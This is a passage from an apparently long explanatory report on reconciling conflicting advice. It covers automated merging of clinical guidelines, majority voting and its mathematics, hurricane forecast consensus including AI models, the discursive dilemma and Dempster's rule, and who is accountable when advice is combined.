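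If no such values exist, the guidelines conflict directly, as when one prescribes aspirin and the other forbids it. Most conflicts are indirect, because neither guideline mentions the other's drug. To catch these, clinical experts list dangerous combinations, which the program adds as further constraints. They also list repairs. When the program finds no solution, it identifies the constraint that failed, applies a matching repair and tries again.

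The paper's example is a patient with dangerously high blood pressure and a clot in a deep vein. The patient once reacted badly to heparin, the usual anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clotting), so the clot guideline recommends a different one. But any anticoagulant could cause bleeding in the brain while the patient's blood pressure is so high. The program finds no solution, so it replaces the anticoagulant with a filter that doctors implant in a large vein to catch clots, and solves the problem again. The new plan combines the filter with blood pressure tablets.

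Wilk and colleagues call the result a "safe therapy", but it is safe only from the dangers on the list. The list in this example includes "hypertensive urgency", in which very high blood pressure has not yet damaged any organs, but omits "hypertensive emergency", in which it has. A patient with the worse condition and no history of bleeding could therefore receive an anticoagulant without any warning, though the danger is presumably at least as great. Wilk and colleagues chose a few rules for illustration. A hospital would need many more, and its patients would still be unprotected wherever an expert had forgotten a rule.

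### Aspirin for a patient with an ulcer

In the group's standard example, a patient with a duodenal ulcer (a sore in the first part of the small intestine) has a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. Aspirin helps prevent another clot but can make the ulcer bleed.

If the ulcer guideline stopped aspirin and the TIA guideline started it, the two would conflict directly. Michalowski, Wilk and colleagues, in *Using First-Order Logic to Represent Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2014), treat the conflict as indirect. Their two charts, which simplify NICE guidelines, do not contradict each other. The danger appears in a separate rule:

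ulcer ∧ aspirin ∧ ¬PPI

The symbols mean "and" and "not". A PPI (proton-pump inhibitor) reduces stomach acid. So under the rule, aspirin is a problem for this patient only if nobody prescribes a PPI with it.

The program works through the case as follows:

1. It combines both charts with the patient's test results. The patient has no sign of the bacterium that causes many ulcers, and the TIA symptoms have cleared.
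2. It checks the charts for contradictions and finds none.
3. It checks whether the dangerous combination occurs in every plan that fits the facts. It does.
4. It looks for a repair. One rule applies to ulcer patients who take aspirin without dipyridamole, another drug against clots, and replaces the aspirin with clopidogrel, a third. The other rule applies to those who take both aspirin and dipyridamole. It adds a PPI and cuts the aspirin by 50 milligrams.
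5. It applies the second rule, which lowers the aspirin from 300 to 250 milligrams, and checks the plan again. The dangerous combination has gone.

The program then gives the physician the finished plan and the assumptions behind it. One assumption, that the patient has an elevated risk of stroke, determined the repair, but the patient's data do not include the level of risk. The TIA chart adds dipyridamole only if the risk is elevated. If the risk were negligible, the chart would give aspirin alone, and the program would switch the patient to clopidogrel. The paper requires a repair rule's condition to hold in every possible plan, so neither rule should have qualified until someone recorded the stroke risk.

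The same test can also miss a danger. If nobody had recorded whether the symptoms had cleared, some possible plans would include aspirin and others would not, so the dangerous combination would not occur in all of them. The program would report no interaction and could then choose a plan with aspirin and no PPI. The constraint-based version avoids this error because it forbids the combination in any plan it returns.

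A repair can pass the final check without being good medicine. Both repairs would pass, because the rule mentions only aspirin. But the American Academy of Family Physicians has summarised a trial that compared similar treatments in patients whose ulcers had bled before. Bleeding returned in 8.6% of those on clopidogrel and 0.7% of those on aspirin with a PPI. The example patient's ulcer may never have bled, so these figures may not apply exactly, but they suggest that clopidogrel alone could be much the worse repair. The other repair also lowers the aspirin dose by 50 milligrams, although adding the PPI is enough to satisfy the rule and the paper cites no evidence for the reduction.

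Patients may also refuse a drug meant to protect them from the side effects of others. Another illustrative patient in the study by Dumbreck and colleagues takes aspirin and clopidogrel after a heart attack. Her doctor offers her a PPI to protect her stomach, but she declines because she is still getting used to taking five drugs for her heart.

### How the methods compare

*Towards a goal-oriented methodology* describes GoCom, a system that starts from what each treatment is meant to achieve. GoCom labels the actions in each guideline with goals and standard drug codes. It then looks for cases where one guideline starts a drug that another stops, and for treatments with opposite effects, such as raising and lowering blood pressure. Because the codes place each drug within a wider class, GoCom could detect a conflict if an ulcer guideline stopped all anti-inflammatory painkillers and a TIA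 guideline started aspirin, even if the ulcer guideline never named aspirin.

GoCom also has better evidence that it helps people. In the first test, ten final-stage medical students planned treatment for two written cases, with and without the system. In the second, 27 students and interns worked on six cases. Completeness measures how much of the right plan they included, and correctness measures how much of what they proposed was right.

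| Test | Completeness without GoCom | Completeness with GoCom | Correctness without GoCom | Correctness with GoCom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Every improvement except the rise in correctness in the first test was statistically significant. The participants' errors were mostly omissions, so a system that reminds them of each goal can help a great deal. Experienced doctors might forget less and so gain less. The tests used written cases, so they cannot show whether patients would do better. GoCom detects only those two kinds of conflict. It could miss an interaction between two drugs with unrelated effects, which the constraint-based method would catch if an expert had listed the pair.

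The constraint-based method handles only two guidelines at a time and cannot adjust doses. The logic-based version can change a dose, as the aspirin example shows, but it is awkward for calculations involving doses and time. Wilk and Michalowski's group later developed MitPlan, which treats the whole task as a planning problem. Its actions have durations, so the planner can account for timing when it arranges them. A second version puts the possible repairs into the chart from the start, so the planner can consider them together. MitPlan still depends on experts to write the repairs and cannot supply any they leave out.

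In *A community-of-practice-based evaluation methodology for knowledge intensive computational methods* (2023), Van Woensel, Tu and colleagues had six research groups apply their own methods to a shared set of cases. All six solved two of the cases, but the researchers concluded that no method yet offered a comprehensive solution. They did not rank the methods because their aim was to understand how each one worked. The developers reported on their own systems, so their reports of gaps are more convincing than their reports of success.

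### Using language models

Writing all these charts and rules by hand takes experts a lot of time. Language models can read guidelines as published, and could detect a conflict that nobody has written a rule for. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (2026) applies them to diets, in Turkish and English. Whole grains and legumes suit a patient with diabetes but contain phosphorus and potassium, which the patient may have to limit if they also have kidney disease. Losing weight without losing muscle takes more protein than a patient with advanced kidney disease should eat. The paper envisages software that drafts a plan for a dietitian to check.

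Such a draft may be hard to check. The constraint-based program can show which dangerous combinations it ruled out and which repair it used. A language model can write a sensible explanation of its plan, but the explanation does not prove that the model checked every relevant pair of recommendations. A language model could draft the plan and a rule-based program could then check it against a list of known dangerous interactions. This would catch those interactions, but someone would still have to judge whether an unfamiliar repair was good treatment.

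*From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* (2026) gives language models a more limited role. It is a tutorial on reconciling guidelines from medical societies that disagree about the same disease, with penile cancer as its example. This differs from merging plans for several diseases because the guidelines give competing answers to the same question. The model helps turn the disagreements into statements for a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. The experts then decide what to recommend, so it is clear who wrote any compromise before it reaches a patient. This process takes far too long for one person's prescription, but it could work for combinations of diseases that doctors see every week.

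### What prescribers said

Another approach is to learn from patients' records what happened to people with similar combinations of diseases. OPTIMAL, a research project in England, is developing a machine-learning tool that does this to predict how different drugs would affect a patient's main problem and other conditions. In two interview studies, researchers asked clinicians in the West Midlands about choosing treatment for a patient with several conditions, usually an antidepressant for someone who also had physical illnesses.

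Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*. Thirteen said that treating patients with several conditions often meant working outside the guidelines for single conditions. One GP described "trying to weigh up which is more important, depression or kidney failure" in a ten-minute appointment. Sixteen said an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision, and nine said they would trust a recommendation more if the AI tool explained the reasons for it.

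d’Elia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of an AI-based clinical decision support tool for prescribing*, showed a mock-up of the tool to 15 prescribers. Most liked it, but several worried about what to do when it disagreed with a guideline. One GP thought there would be no time to consult both and that a doctor would have to choose one before the appointment began. Another feared that it might promote a drug that was unsafe for the patient, because it did not check its suggestions against guidelines. A tool that considers all of a patient's diseases together can thus become one more adviser in the conflict.

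The two kinds of advice also rest on different evidence. Guidelines tend to rely on clinical trials, while the tool learns from past prescriptions. Trials are better at showing that a drug caused an effect. If doctors often gave a certain antidepressant to people who were already gaining weight, the drug could look like the cause in the prescription data. But trials often exclude patients with several diseases, so a guideline may have little evidence about such a patient. Neither source should rank first in every case.

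The prescribers disagreed about the legal risk. One GP wondered whether doctors might be "more liable for not using the tool", and another would find it hard to go against the tool's recommendation. In the earlier interviews, two clinicians thought that a tool could protect them by documenting the reasons for a decision. These are opinions about a product that nobody had yet used on patients. Thirteen of the 15 prescribers had also taken part in an earlier interview study for the project, so the two sets of interviews probably share participants and should not count as independent evidence.

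### Who answers for the repair

If the ulcer patient takes the merged plan's 250 milligrams of aspirin and then has a stroke, the TIA guideline's writers can point out that their chart called for 300. The ulcer guideline's writers can reply that their guideline was not about preventing strokes. Guideline writers may also disclaim responsibility in advance. *Perforated and bleeding peptic ulcer*, a guideline from the World Society of Emergency Surgery, places responsibility for results on those who give the treatment, "and not with the consensus group". This is reasonable up to a point, because a committee cannot examine every patient or foresee every combination of diseases.

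The developers also leave the decision to the doctor. An earlier paper on the ulcer example, *Automatic Mitigation of Adverse Interactions in Pairs of Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2013), describes the program as a tool that alerts the doctor. The doctor then becomes the obvious person to blame for a repair that somebody else wrote, a position Elish calls the moral crumple zone. A doctor with ten minutes can ask whether the patient has a high risk of stroke, but she can hardly review the evidence for every rule in the software.

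A fairer review would identify which part of the work went wrong. Whoever wrote the repair rule should explain the 50 milligrams. If the program missed a dangerous combination, the review should establish who maintained the list and whether they should have known about the combination. If the assumed stroke risk was wrong, the physician should explain why she accepted it. A rule-based program makes these questions easier to answer, because it reports the conflict it found and the repair it applied. A hospital that uses a language model would need to save at least the patient data, the guidelines and the model's output to allow a similar review.

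Someone could also take responsibility for a repair before anyone uses it. Guideline writers already do this for some common problems. BMJ Best Practice's *Transient ischaemic attack* tells doctors to give a PPI to patients who get indigestion from aspirin, and clopidogrel to those who cannot tolerate aspirin. Publishers can do this too. The British Geriatrics Society's *Real world clinical decision support* describes the BMJ's Comorbidities Manager, which gives guidance on treating conditions together and is free to health service staff in England, Scotland and Wales. A hospital that writes its own repairs could require a named doctor and pharmacist to approve each one and withdraw it when the evidence changes.

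This cannot cover everyone. *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, by a working group of guideline developers, describes the difficulty of writing useful recommendations without getting lost in thousands of combinations of diseases. For rare combinations, the prescriber will have to work out a solution with the patient, perhaps with a specialist's help. One prescriber interviewed by d’Elia and colleagues thought that accountability in such cases meant being able to justify what one did, even if it turned out to be wrong. On that view, the prescriber should record which recommendation she set aside, why, and what the patient wanted.

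## Combining conflicting outputs by formula

Merging treatment plans works because each guideline covers a different disease. When two of three scan readers label the same shadow "cancer" and the third labels it "scar", their answers can't be merged. The hospital can combine them by formula, such as a majority vote. A formula is quick and applies the same rule to every patient, but different formulas can produce opposite decisions from the same answers, and someone has to choose which one to use.

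### Majority voting

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose each of three scan readers is right about 70% of patients, and one reader's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority is then right in two kinds of case:

- All three readers are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.
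- Exactly two are right. Any of the three could be the one who errs, so the probability is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441.

These add up to 0.784, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time, although no reader is right more than 70% of the time. With five such readers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. As long as each reader is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows.

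The improvement is an average over all patients. The three readers agree on 37% of patients, and are then right 92.7% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so its answer deserves no more confidence than a single reader's.

All this assumes independent errors. When errors are correlated, the result depends on how they overlap. In every row below, each reader misjudges 30 of 100 patients.

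| How the errors overlap | Patients the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| All three readers are wrong about the same 30 patients | 70 |
| The readers err independently | about 78 |
| No two readers are wrong about the same patient | 100 |
| Exactly two readers share every error | 55 |

In the last row, the readers make 90 errors in total, always two on the same patient, so the majority is wrong about 45 patients. The hospital would do better with one reader. That pattern is contrived, but a milder version could easily occur. If two of the three products run the same model under different brand names, they always agree and outvote the third. The majority is then right 70% of the time, the same as one reader alone, so the hospital gains nothing by paying for the other two.

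Correlated errors do not always make majority voting less accurate, however. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give an example in which all three advisers are right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and all three are wrong the remaining 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are strongly correlated, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than if the errors were independent. The majority is always right when the advisers split, but only 71% of the time when they all agree. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its readers are wrong together, because it cannot tell from a single correlation figure whether voting helps.

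### Larger panels look more divided

Adding advisers makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes disagreement more common. Sasahara and colleagues define "visible dissent" as a vote with at least two advisers on each side. If each of K independent advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of visible dissent is

1 − p^(K−1)(Kq + p) − q^(K−1)(Kp + q)

A panel visibly splits when at least two advisers are right and at least two are wrong. The probability of a split is 1 minus the chance that at most one adviser is wrong, minus the chance that at most one is right. With 20 advisers who are each independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel visibly splits in about 61% of cases.

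At lower accuracies, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. The two can happen together, and usually do.

| Accuracy of each adviser | Panel size at which visible dissent first becomes as likely as a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 |
| 70% | 14 |
| 75% | 32 |
| 80% or more | never |

The 80% boundary comes from comparing two rates. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each adviser added to a large panel multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p. At 70% accuracy these factors are about 0.92 and 0.70, so near-unanimity disappears much faster than wrong majorities do. At 90% they are 0.60 and 0.90, so wrong majorities disappear faster. The factors are equal when p = 4q, which is 80% accuracy. The boundary describes large panels and is not a standard for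 buying advisers, since an adviser with 79% accuracy is hardly worse than one with 81%.

The size of the majority is more useful to a decision-maker. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. But if the panel splits 8 to 6, the probability of that vote is proportional to 0.7⁸ × 0.3⁶ if the eight are right and 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁸ if the six are right. The ratio is 49 to 9, so the majority is right with probability 49/58, or 84.5%.

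Only the margin matters in this calculation. A vote of 51 to 49 among 100 such advisers also gives 84.5%, and so do two advisers who agree. A vote of 11 to 3 gives 99.9%. A hospital that printed "93.8% reliable" beside every verdict would mislead its surgeons about both close and lopsided votes, so it should display the margin. Experiments can test whether people then trust the verdict to the right degree.

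These figures depend on every case being equally hard. Suppose instead that the advisers are right 89% of the time on half the cases and 51% on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of 14 advisers is right only 76.5% of the time.

In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, fairly strong correlation between the errors of 14 advisers reduced visible dissent from 95% of cases to 63%. It also raised the chance that all 14 were wrong together from about one in 20 million to one in 66. This matters for language models, because an audit cited in the paper found that nine of them supplied only about two independent votes.

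Asking one model the same question many times does not avoid the problem. Even if the samples are independent, a majority of 14 will be wrong 93.8% of the time when the model has only a 30% chance of answering that question correctly. The votes would be just as divided if the chance were 70%, so the split can't be used to tell whether the majority is right.

### Learning weights from past errors

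A majority vote also counts a poor adviser as much as a good one. Suppose one independent reader is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the hospital would do better to follow the best reader alone. Even when both weaker readers contradict the stronger one, the odds are 4 to 1 that the stronger one is right. A weighted vote can account for these differences in accuracy if someone has kept a record of each adviser's errors.

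Hurricane forecasters have kept such records for decades. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast for each active storm in its area, predicting the storm's path and strength up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult several kinds of models. Some solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, some use the statistics of past storms, and newer AI models learn patterns from decades of weather data. The models' predictions often differ, and within days it is clear which was closest.

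The Center combines several of these models in a formula called HCCA, the corrected consensus. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* that the formula weights the models by past performance and tries to correct their biases. In a simplified example, one model predicts that a storm will come ashore 100 miles east of a town, and another predicts that it will hit the town itself. The simple average is 50 miles east. But suppose the first model's past forecasts have been 10 miles too far east on average, and its record gives it a weight of 0.8. The corrected forecast is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0, or 72 miles east.

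The formula derives its weights from training forecasts. *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* reports that in 2015 the main European model and the average of a set of American forecasts had the largest average weights for storm tracks. The weights for storm strength were more varied, which makes sense because a model that predicts a storm's path well may predict its winds badly.

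In 2025 the Center began using AI models in its operations, including one from Google DeepMind. The table shows the average distance that year between forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (about 1.85 kilometres each).

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
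| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Corrected consensus | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Simple average | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 | 26.8 | 64.7 | 128.3 |
| DeepMind's model | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |

The corrected consensus did better than the simple average in every column, but the two combine different sets of models, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. DeepMind's model did best in four of the six columns, often by a wide margin, though the five-day figures are based on only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts. The model did less well on storm strength, where it roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic but did worse than the corrected consensus at every range in the Pacific.

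The best single adviser on storm tracks, DeepMind's model, was not included in the formula. A formula that learns from past errors cannot weigh a new model, and forecasters had the same problem. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the 2025 season nobody knew how much weight to give DeepMind's forecasts. By 1 June 2026 the National Hurricane Center had added the model to some of its simple averages, but its *NHC Track and Intensity Models* still did not list the model among the corrected consensus's inputs. CIRA (2026), a research institute that works with the Center, had described efforts to include it that April.

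An upgrade can cause the opposite problem. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) describes a European AI model that badly underestimated storm strength until its developers introduced a correction in August 2026. In tests on the previous year's storms, the correction cut the error to a third. A formula trained before the correction to add wind speed to that model's forecasts would add too much until somebody retrained it.

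### Why one office still signs the forecast

DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Local 10 reports that by 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and Pacific. The corrected consensus was the best guide to storm strength. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific, since the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

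Averaging the forecasts for that hurricane, Isaias, would have hidden a split between two groups of models. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the physics-based models favoured a slower, weaker storm making landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models favoured a faster, stronger one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Isaias struck Destin, Florida. DeepMind's forecast was the closest, and the main physics-based forecasts were too far west and at least a day late. An even average of the two groups would have pointed somewhere in between and given the wrong time. Lowry's figures come from HurriLab, a company whose founder, Wallace Hogsett, previously led the Center's adoption of AI models.

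The Center doesn't simply publish the output of DeepMind's model, good as it is, partly because forecasts need to be steady. A county can't easily reverse an evacuation order six hours later because a model's forecast has changed. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest average error, but they jumped back and forth before settling on a more easterly track. The official forecast moved east gradually, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought it had settled on the right track sooner.

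The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Cangialosi and colleagues found that its official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 changed less from one cycle to the next than the corrected consensus did. People can also use information that the models lack. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, pointed out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. There is some evidence that this helps. For Atlantic storms that were strengthening rapidly, or that forecasters expected to, official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 had smaller errors than the models at almost every range.

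Even so, accuracy has become a weaker argument for human control. The Center still claims on its models page that official forecasts have smaller average errors than any individual model. That may be true over several seasons, but the Center's own figures for 2025 show it was false for storm tracks at most ranges.

The better argument is that an office can answer for a forecast. The Center issues one forecast that the public can hold it to, and it publishes its errors every year. Under a US law on government performance, it has targets for its two-day forecasts. In 2025 it missed both Atlantic targets, with an average track error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52 and a wind-speed error of 13.7 knots against a goal of 10. It blamed the wind-speed miss on an unusually high share of rapidly strengthening storms. DeepMind also publishes forecasts, but no law requires it to explain a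 bad one to a county that evacuated the wrong area because of it.

### When majorities contradict each other

A storm's position is a single quantity, so any average of forecasts is at least a possible position. But advice about surgery often consists of several connected judgments, and voting on each one separately can produce conclusions that contradict each other.

Suppose a hospital should operate if and only if the disease is present and the patient can survive surgery. Three advisers each judge both conditions and conclude whether the hospital should operate.

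| | The disease is present | The patient can survive surgery | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser B | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent, but the panel decides by separate two-to-one votes that the disease is present, that the patient can survive surgery, and that the hospital should not operate. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described the same problem in courts, where each element of a claim may win a majority of the judges even though a majority rejects the claim itself.

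A cleverer formula will not remove the difficulty. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no formula for two or more advisers can meet all of the following conditions when the statements include two separate claims, their combination ("both are true") and the denials of each:

- **Universal domain.** The formula works for every possible set of consistent answers from the advisers.
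- **Anonymity.** Swapping which adviser gave which answers makes no difference.
- **Systematicity.** The result for each statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- **Rational results.** The panel accepts either each statement or its denial, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The proof for three advisers starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of "yes" votes counts and that the same number has the same effect for every statement. If a statement receives two "yes" votes, its denial receives one, and the panel must accept exactly one of them. So the panel either accepts every statement with two votes and rejects every statement with one, or does the reverse.

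Majority voting is the first option, and it fails in the example above. The reverse rule, which accepts a statement with one vote and rejects it with two, fails for a different panel, in which adviser A answers "yes" to everything, B accepts only that the patient can survive surgery, and C answers "no" to everything. The rule then accepts "operate", which has one vote, and rejects "the patient can survive surgery", which has two. Since these are the only two options, no formula meets every condition.

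A hospital must give up at least one condition to avoid the contradiction. If it gives up anonymity, it can follow a single adviser and ignore the rest. It can also let the panel leave some questions open, for instance by accepting a statement only when more than two-thirds of the advisers support it. This threshold prevents the contradiction, but it requires three advisers to be unanimous, so the panel in the example would decide nothing. The hospital could assume that the advisers will never disagree in this pattern, but it has little reason to. Most practical systems give up systematicity and treat some statements as more basic than others.

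### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

One method is to vote only on the two premises and work out the decision from the results, in which case the hospital in the example operates. The other is to vote only on the conclusion, in which case it doesn't. Anyone who chose the method after seeing the answers could therefore decide whether the hospital operates.

The two methods make different kinds of mistake. Suppose each of three advisers is right about each premise 70% of the time, with all errors independent. If both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to an operation only when both majorities are right, which has probability 0.784 × 0.784, or 61.5%. Voting on the recommendations leads to an operation only 48.5% of the time, because each adviser recommends it with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

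| True situation | Mistake | Error rate, voting on premises | Error rate, voting on conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | Refusing a needed operation | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| Only one is true | Operating wrongly | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Neither is true | Operating wrongly | 4.7% | 2.3% |

If 1,000 patients are divided equally among the four possible situations ("only one is true" covers two), voting on the premises results in 96 needed operations being refused and 96 unnecessary ones being approved. Voting on the conclusion results in 129 wrong refusals and 63 wrong approvals. The total errors are about 193 and 191, so overall accuracy gives the hospital hardly any reason to prefer either method. The hospital has to decide whether an unnecessary operation is worse than a missed one, a judgment about patients' interests that a vendor may already have made without mentioning it.

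With 101 advisers, voting on the premises almost never errs, but voting on the conclusion gets worse at approving needed operations, succeeding only about 42% of the time. Each adviser recommends a needed operation 49% of the time, and below 50% Condorcet's argument reverses, so a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. To avoid this, advisers would need to be right about each premise more than about 71% of the time.

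Voting on the premises also lets the hospital send each question to the systems that are good at it. Scan readers can vote on the disease and surgical risk models on survival, although none of them could reasonably vote on the whole decision. The surgeon can then give the patient or a review board the reasons for the decision. If the panel voted on the conclusion instead, the surgeon in the example would have to explain a refusal even though most of the panel accepted both grounds for operating. But premise voting depends on someone listing the right premises. If the patient does not want surgery, the hospital should not operate, even if majorities accept both premises.

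### Two confident experts

Some formulas combine degrees of confidence instead of votes. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a well-known example of how this can go wrong, which is worked through in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, 2025). Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One is 99% confident of meningitis and the other is 99% confident of concussion. Both give the remaining 1% to the tumour, so each rules out the other's diagnosis.

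The example uses Dempster's rule, from a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. The rule multiplies the two doctors' confidence for every pair of diagnoses, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and scales up the rest to 100%. The contradictory pairs are meningitis with concussion (0.99 × 0.99), meningitis with tumour (0.99 × 0.01) and tumour with concussion (0.01 × 0.99), which add up to 0.9999. The only pair left is the one in which both doctors answer "tumour", worth 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Scaling up turns this into 100% confidence in a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

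Multiplying probabilities can be reasonable. If a disease had a 50% chance beforehand, and each of two independent tests alone would raise that to 70%, multiplying gives odds of 0.49 to 0.09, or a probability of 84.5%. This is the same calculation as for the panel that split 8 to 6. An average would stay at 70%, even though the two tests support each other.

One defence of Dempster's rule is that its answer follows from what the doctors claimed. If the first is certain that it isn't concussion, the second is certain that it isn't meningitis, and both are right, only a tumour is left. On this view, the fault lies with the zeros the doctors assigned, because no careful doctor would completely rule out a colleague's diagnosis. The arithmetic gives this defence a good deal of support. The table compares the original result with several alternatives.

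| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Same rule, but each doctor gives the other's diagnosis 0.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Same rule, but 10% of each doctor's confidence stays uncommitted | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Conflicting share left undecided | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Simple average | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0% |

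In the second row, each doctor moves a tenth of a percentage point from their preferred diagnosis to the other's, and the result for the tumour falls from 100% to under 5%. The third row uses Shafer's discounting method, which allows for the possibility that a source is unreliable. Both repairs work, but they also show that tiny differences in the doctors' inputs can reverse the original rule's result. An AI adviser may well output a zero only because its developers rounded a small number.

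The fourth row follows a proposal by the computer scientist Ronald Yager to treat conflict as ignorance. It is the most cautious method, but it discards the useful information that each of the two leading diagnoses has strong support from one doctor.

Bychkova and colleagues reject Dempster's rule in favour of possibility theory, which grades how possible each answer is without requiring the grades to add up to 100%. They propose taking the lower of the two doctors' grades for each diagnosis, and report that meningitis and concussion are then fully possible and the tumour barely possible. But their rule does not produce these results. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a grade of zero, so the lower grade is zero for both meningitis and concussion and 0.01 for the tumour, which still ranks first. Taking the higher grade would produce the results they report.

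Their practical advice is sensible and does not depend on the calculation. A system should report severe conflict and recommend more tests instead of giving a confident answer that hides the conflict. In the example, the most important output is the 0.9999 that Dempster's rule discards, because it shows that at least one of the doctors made a serious mistake.

### Who answers for the formula

If the hospital treats this patient for a tumour, neither doctor can explain why, because neither recommended it. The same is true of the panel that accepted both reasons for surgery but rejected the surgery itself. Someone who examined the advisers one at a time would find nothing unusual. The person who chose the formula can explain the result and should be accountable for that choice.

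At the National Hurricane Center, it is fairly clear who answers for a combined forecast. *A Description of the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP) Corrected Consensus Approach* (Penny, Simon and colleagues, 2018) explains that the center's own staff built the corrected consensus in 2015. The center's *Release Notes* (2026) list the main developers of its forecasting software by name, and the software logs which models went into each consensus forecast. An investigator could find out whether a bad forecast came from the models, the weights or a specialist who departed from the consensus.

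Hospitals are more likely to buy a formula than to build one. A vendor may sell a "three-model consensus" without explaining how the votes are counted or whether two of the models share a developer. The vendor should answer for how the formula works and for any claim about its accuracy. The hospital should answer for using it on its own patients and questions. To do that properly, the hospital needs a record of each adviser's output before the formula combined them, so that it can check how often the advisers are wrong about the same cases and whether the weights still suit the advisers' current versions.

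The hospital also has to decide which questions to put to a vote. Sasahara and colleagues argue that aggregation suits questions with a correct answer, such as whether two drugs interact, and that an AI system alone should not decide which questions qualify. They would also keep a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious danger. For example, if 13 systems approve an operation and one reports that the patient is allergic to the anaesthetic, someone should check for the allergy before counting the votes.

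## What people do when several AIs advise them

A hospital can also skip the formula, show the surgeon every adviser's answer and let her choose. The usual reassurance about conflicting AI advice is that the person in charge will sort it out. Researchers have begun to test this claim by giving people several opinions, some of them wrong, and recording what they do.

### First answer, advice, final answer

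Psychologists have a standard design for studying advice, the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. The participant answers a question alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Recording the first answer lets experimenters distinguish people who switched to the advisers' answer from people who already agreed with it. Switching from a right answer to the advisers' wrong one counts as over-reliance, while switching from a wrong answer to a right one shows that the advice helped.

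In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used this design with 348 paid workers from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged 50 profiles on one of three questions: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. In the main experiment, 260 participants received advice from one, three or five AIs.

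The advisers were decision trees, simple models that predict through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right about exactly 35 of the 50 profiles, but not always the same 35. The researchers had therefore built predictive multiplicity into the experiment. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turned the main factors behind each prediction into a short explanation.

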